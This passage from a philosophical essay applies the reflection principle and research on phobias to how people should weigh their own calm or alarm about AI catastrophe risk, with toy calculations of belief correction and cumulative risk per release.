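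The principle fails when the later opinion doesn't come from learning. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample. In one from David Christensen, a person is about to take a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection would require them to be 99% sure of this before taking the drug. In one from William Talbott, a person is eating spaghetti and knows that they will later forget this meal, remembering only that they have spaghetti on one evening in ten. Reflection would require them to be only 10% sure that they are eating spaghetti. Spohn (2023) adds that tiredness, brainwashing and prejudice can also make a later self a poor guide.

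Gradual exposure to AI could make later opinions unreliable in two ways. If repetition merely wears down alarm, people will grow calm whatever the facts are. If people forget that they once thought today's AI impossible, they will have lost important evidence.

Briggs repairs the principle in two ways. People must follow reflection exactly if they are certain they will respond rationally to true evidence. If they aren't certain, they should subtract the error they expect:

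P₀(*A* | P₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r* − *D*

Here *D* is how far they expect the later confidence to exceed what the evidence will support. In the drug case, *D* is the whole difference between 99% and their present confidence, so knowing about the drug does not change their present confidence.

The same correction works for habituation. Suppose a woman puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and gives even odds to two ways the next ten years could affect her. Either she learns from them, in which case she has a 60% chance of ending at 2% and a 40% chance of ending at 47%, which averages out at 20%. Or the years only dull her, and she ends at 2% whatever happens. Altogether she has an 80% chance of ending at 2%, made up of 30 points from learning and 50 from dullness. If a reliable fortune-teller told her today that she would end at 2%, she should move to

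(30 × 2% + 50 × 20%) / 80 ≈ 13%.

Her later calm is some evidence of safety, but far less than it will seem to her then. The odds of dullness are made up, and there is too little research to estimate the real ones.

In van Fraassen's view, a forewarned person can often correct the distortion. He mentions people who predict rain from the pain in their chilblains. When the condition gets worse, they wait for more pain before predicting rain. People who know that exposure dulls alarm could likewise discount their own calm. But chilblain sufferers can learn how much to adjust because they find out the next day whether it rained, and nobody can check a feeling about superhuman AI that way. If people can't correct the distortion at all, van Fraassen doesn't count the resulting state as a real opinion, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

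In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) denies that rationality requires following the reflection principle, but thinks it can be irrational to bring about a change of opinion that violates it. An official who uses a chatbot every day to stop worrying about AI would be doing something like that, unless the official expects to learn whether the worry is justified.

None of these versions supports premise 7. People who follow the principle adjust their present confidence to match what they expect to learn, so they can't use it to show that their present confidence is already right. A Moorean could object that expecting to be alarmed is different from having a reason for alarm. Briggs considers a similar case in which a small-town scientist believes she has made a great discovery but knows that most such scientists come to doubt theirs for good reasons within three months. Briggs concludes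 that if she really expects true evidence that isn't misleading to leave her 1% confident in her discovery, she should be 1% confident already.

### Up close and at a distance

Carlsmith's 42% depends on the person taking seriously the 50% they expect to feel when they meet the model. He asks whether they should, since a frightened person is not always a good judge. In general, he trusts his future self, who will have more data: "The future is a foreign country, but he's been there." He also thinks that some things need experience to grasp. A journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but Carlsmith trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means.

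His counterexample is a phobia of flying. A person who knows that boarding a plane will make a crash seem far more likely should not raise their estimate in advance. According to *Aviophobia and its relationship to stress and epileptic-like symptoms*, this fear varies with distance from the flight, and sufferers rate the danger much higher than it is, often while knowing that their fear is irrational. Researchers can call this an overestimate because accident records exist. *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia* compares the probability of an accident when flying with the probability when using other transport or doing everyday activities. There are no such records for superhuman AI, so nobody can settle in the same way whether the person up close is like a phobic passenger or a soldier.

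Distance doesn't guarantee good judgment either. *Danger expectancies, self-efficacy and insight in spider phobia* found that people with a spider phobia gave higher estimates than others of their chance of being bitten and of the resulting injuries, even when no spider was near. This contradicted the prevailing view that such people can judge the danger accurately from a safe distance. A Moorean who distrusts frightened AI researchers but trusts their own calm because they are further away makes the same assumption.

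A better test is whether seeing something up close gives a person information that bears on the question. A nervous passenger learns nothing about the safety of aircraft by sitting in one. A person who uses a new AI model for a week learns a lot about what it can do, but very little about whether people could correct a far stronger one. So people should defer to their later selves much more about what AI can do than about whether people can control it. When Carlsmith's imagined person goes to 50%, the rise is justified only if the model's ability is a good reason for fear, not merely because seeing the model is frightening.

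Carlsmith's method also requires people to predict their own reactions, which they do badly. A student who replied to him in *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* pointed out that some people who come close to death are terrified and others feel no fear. The student also reported that after he came to feel his beliefs about death and AI on a gut level, he became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work and thought less clearly. His views on AI safety improved somewhat, but he did not think the gain was worth it. Carlsmith answered that how to live with such beliefs is a separate question from whether they are true. A Moorean can accept both points and stop treating their lack of fear as evidence without making themselves afraid.

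In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden rejects the reflection principle altogether. He argues that when we judge whether someone is rational, their past and future selves count no differently from other people. On that view, the later self's opinion deserves weight only because of what they will know, and the opinion of anyone who knows similar things today deserves the same weight. A Moorean who wants to hear from someone with more experience of advanced AI can ask the people testing unreleased models, many of whom are worried.

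### Trusting intuition one step ahead

The best way to repair the reply is to claim less. A modest Moorean could trust their intuition only about the next generation of AI, and revise it when that generation arrives before judging the one after. In the earlier toy calculation, people who corrected half of their error each time were off by 20 points about the next model and would be off by 30 about the one after that. Judging only the next model keeps the error manageable, and people can check that forecast within months.

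This is a sensible way to form expectations about AI products. Forecasters would probably do better if they published and scored one-step predictions. The habit also avoids the fault of van Fraassen's weather forecaster, because a person can set today's confidence to the average confidence they expect to hold later.

But it doesn't answer arguments about distant systems. The argument that superhuman AI would be beyond human control concerns systems many steps away, and the modest Moorean has agreed not to trust their intuition about those. They can no longer reject two premises that each seem 90% likely because the conclusion intuitively seems only 1% likely. They can still dispute a premise, for example by arguing that intelligent systems will tend to share human goals, but their opponents can then examine that argument.

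Confidence about each release also doesn't justify confidence about the whole series. Suppose that before each of twenty releases, someone correctly judges that the next model has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of getting through all twenty is 0.99^20, or 82%, so the overall risk is 18%, even though disaster seems far-fetched each time. At 3% per release, the overall risk is 46%. The risk per release could fall as developers learn or rise as the systems become harder to control, and the person would need a view about systems many releases ahead to know which.

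People need to anticipate problems early enough to respond, and changing course takes society much longer than the time between models. If a law takes 18 months to pass and come into force, and AI time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, the law will apply to systems with time horizons about 18 times as long as those its drafters knew. Legislators who trusted their intuition only about the next model would have no intuition they trusted about the systems they were regulating.
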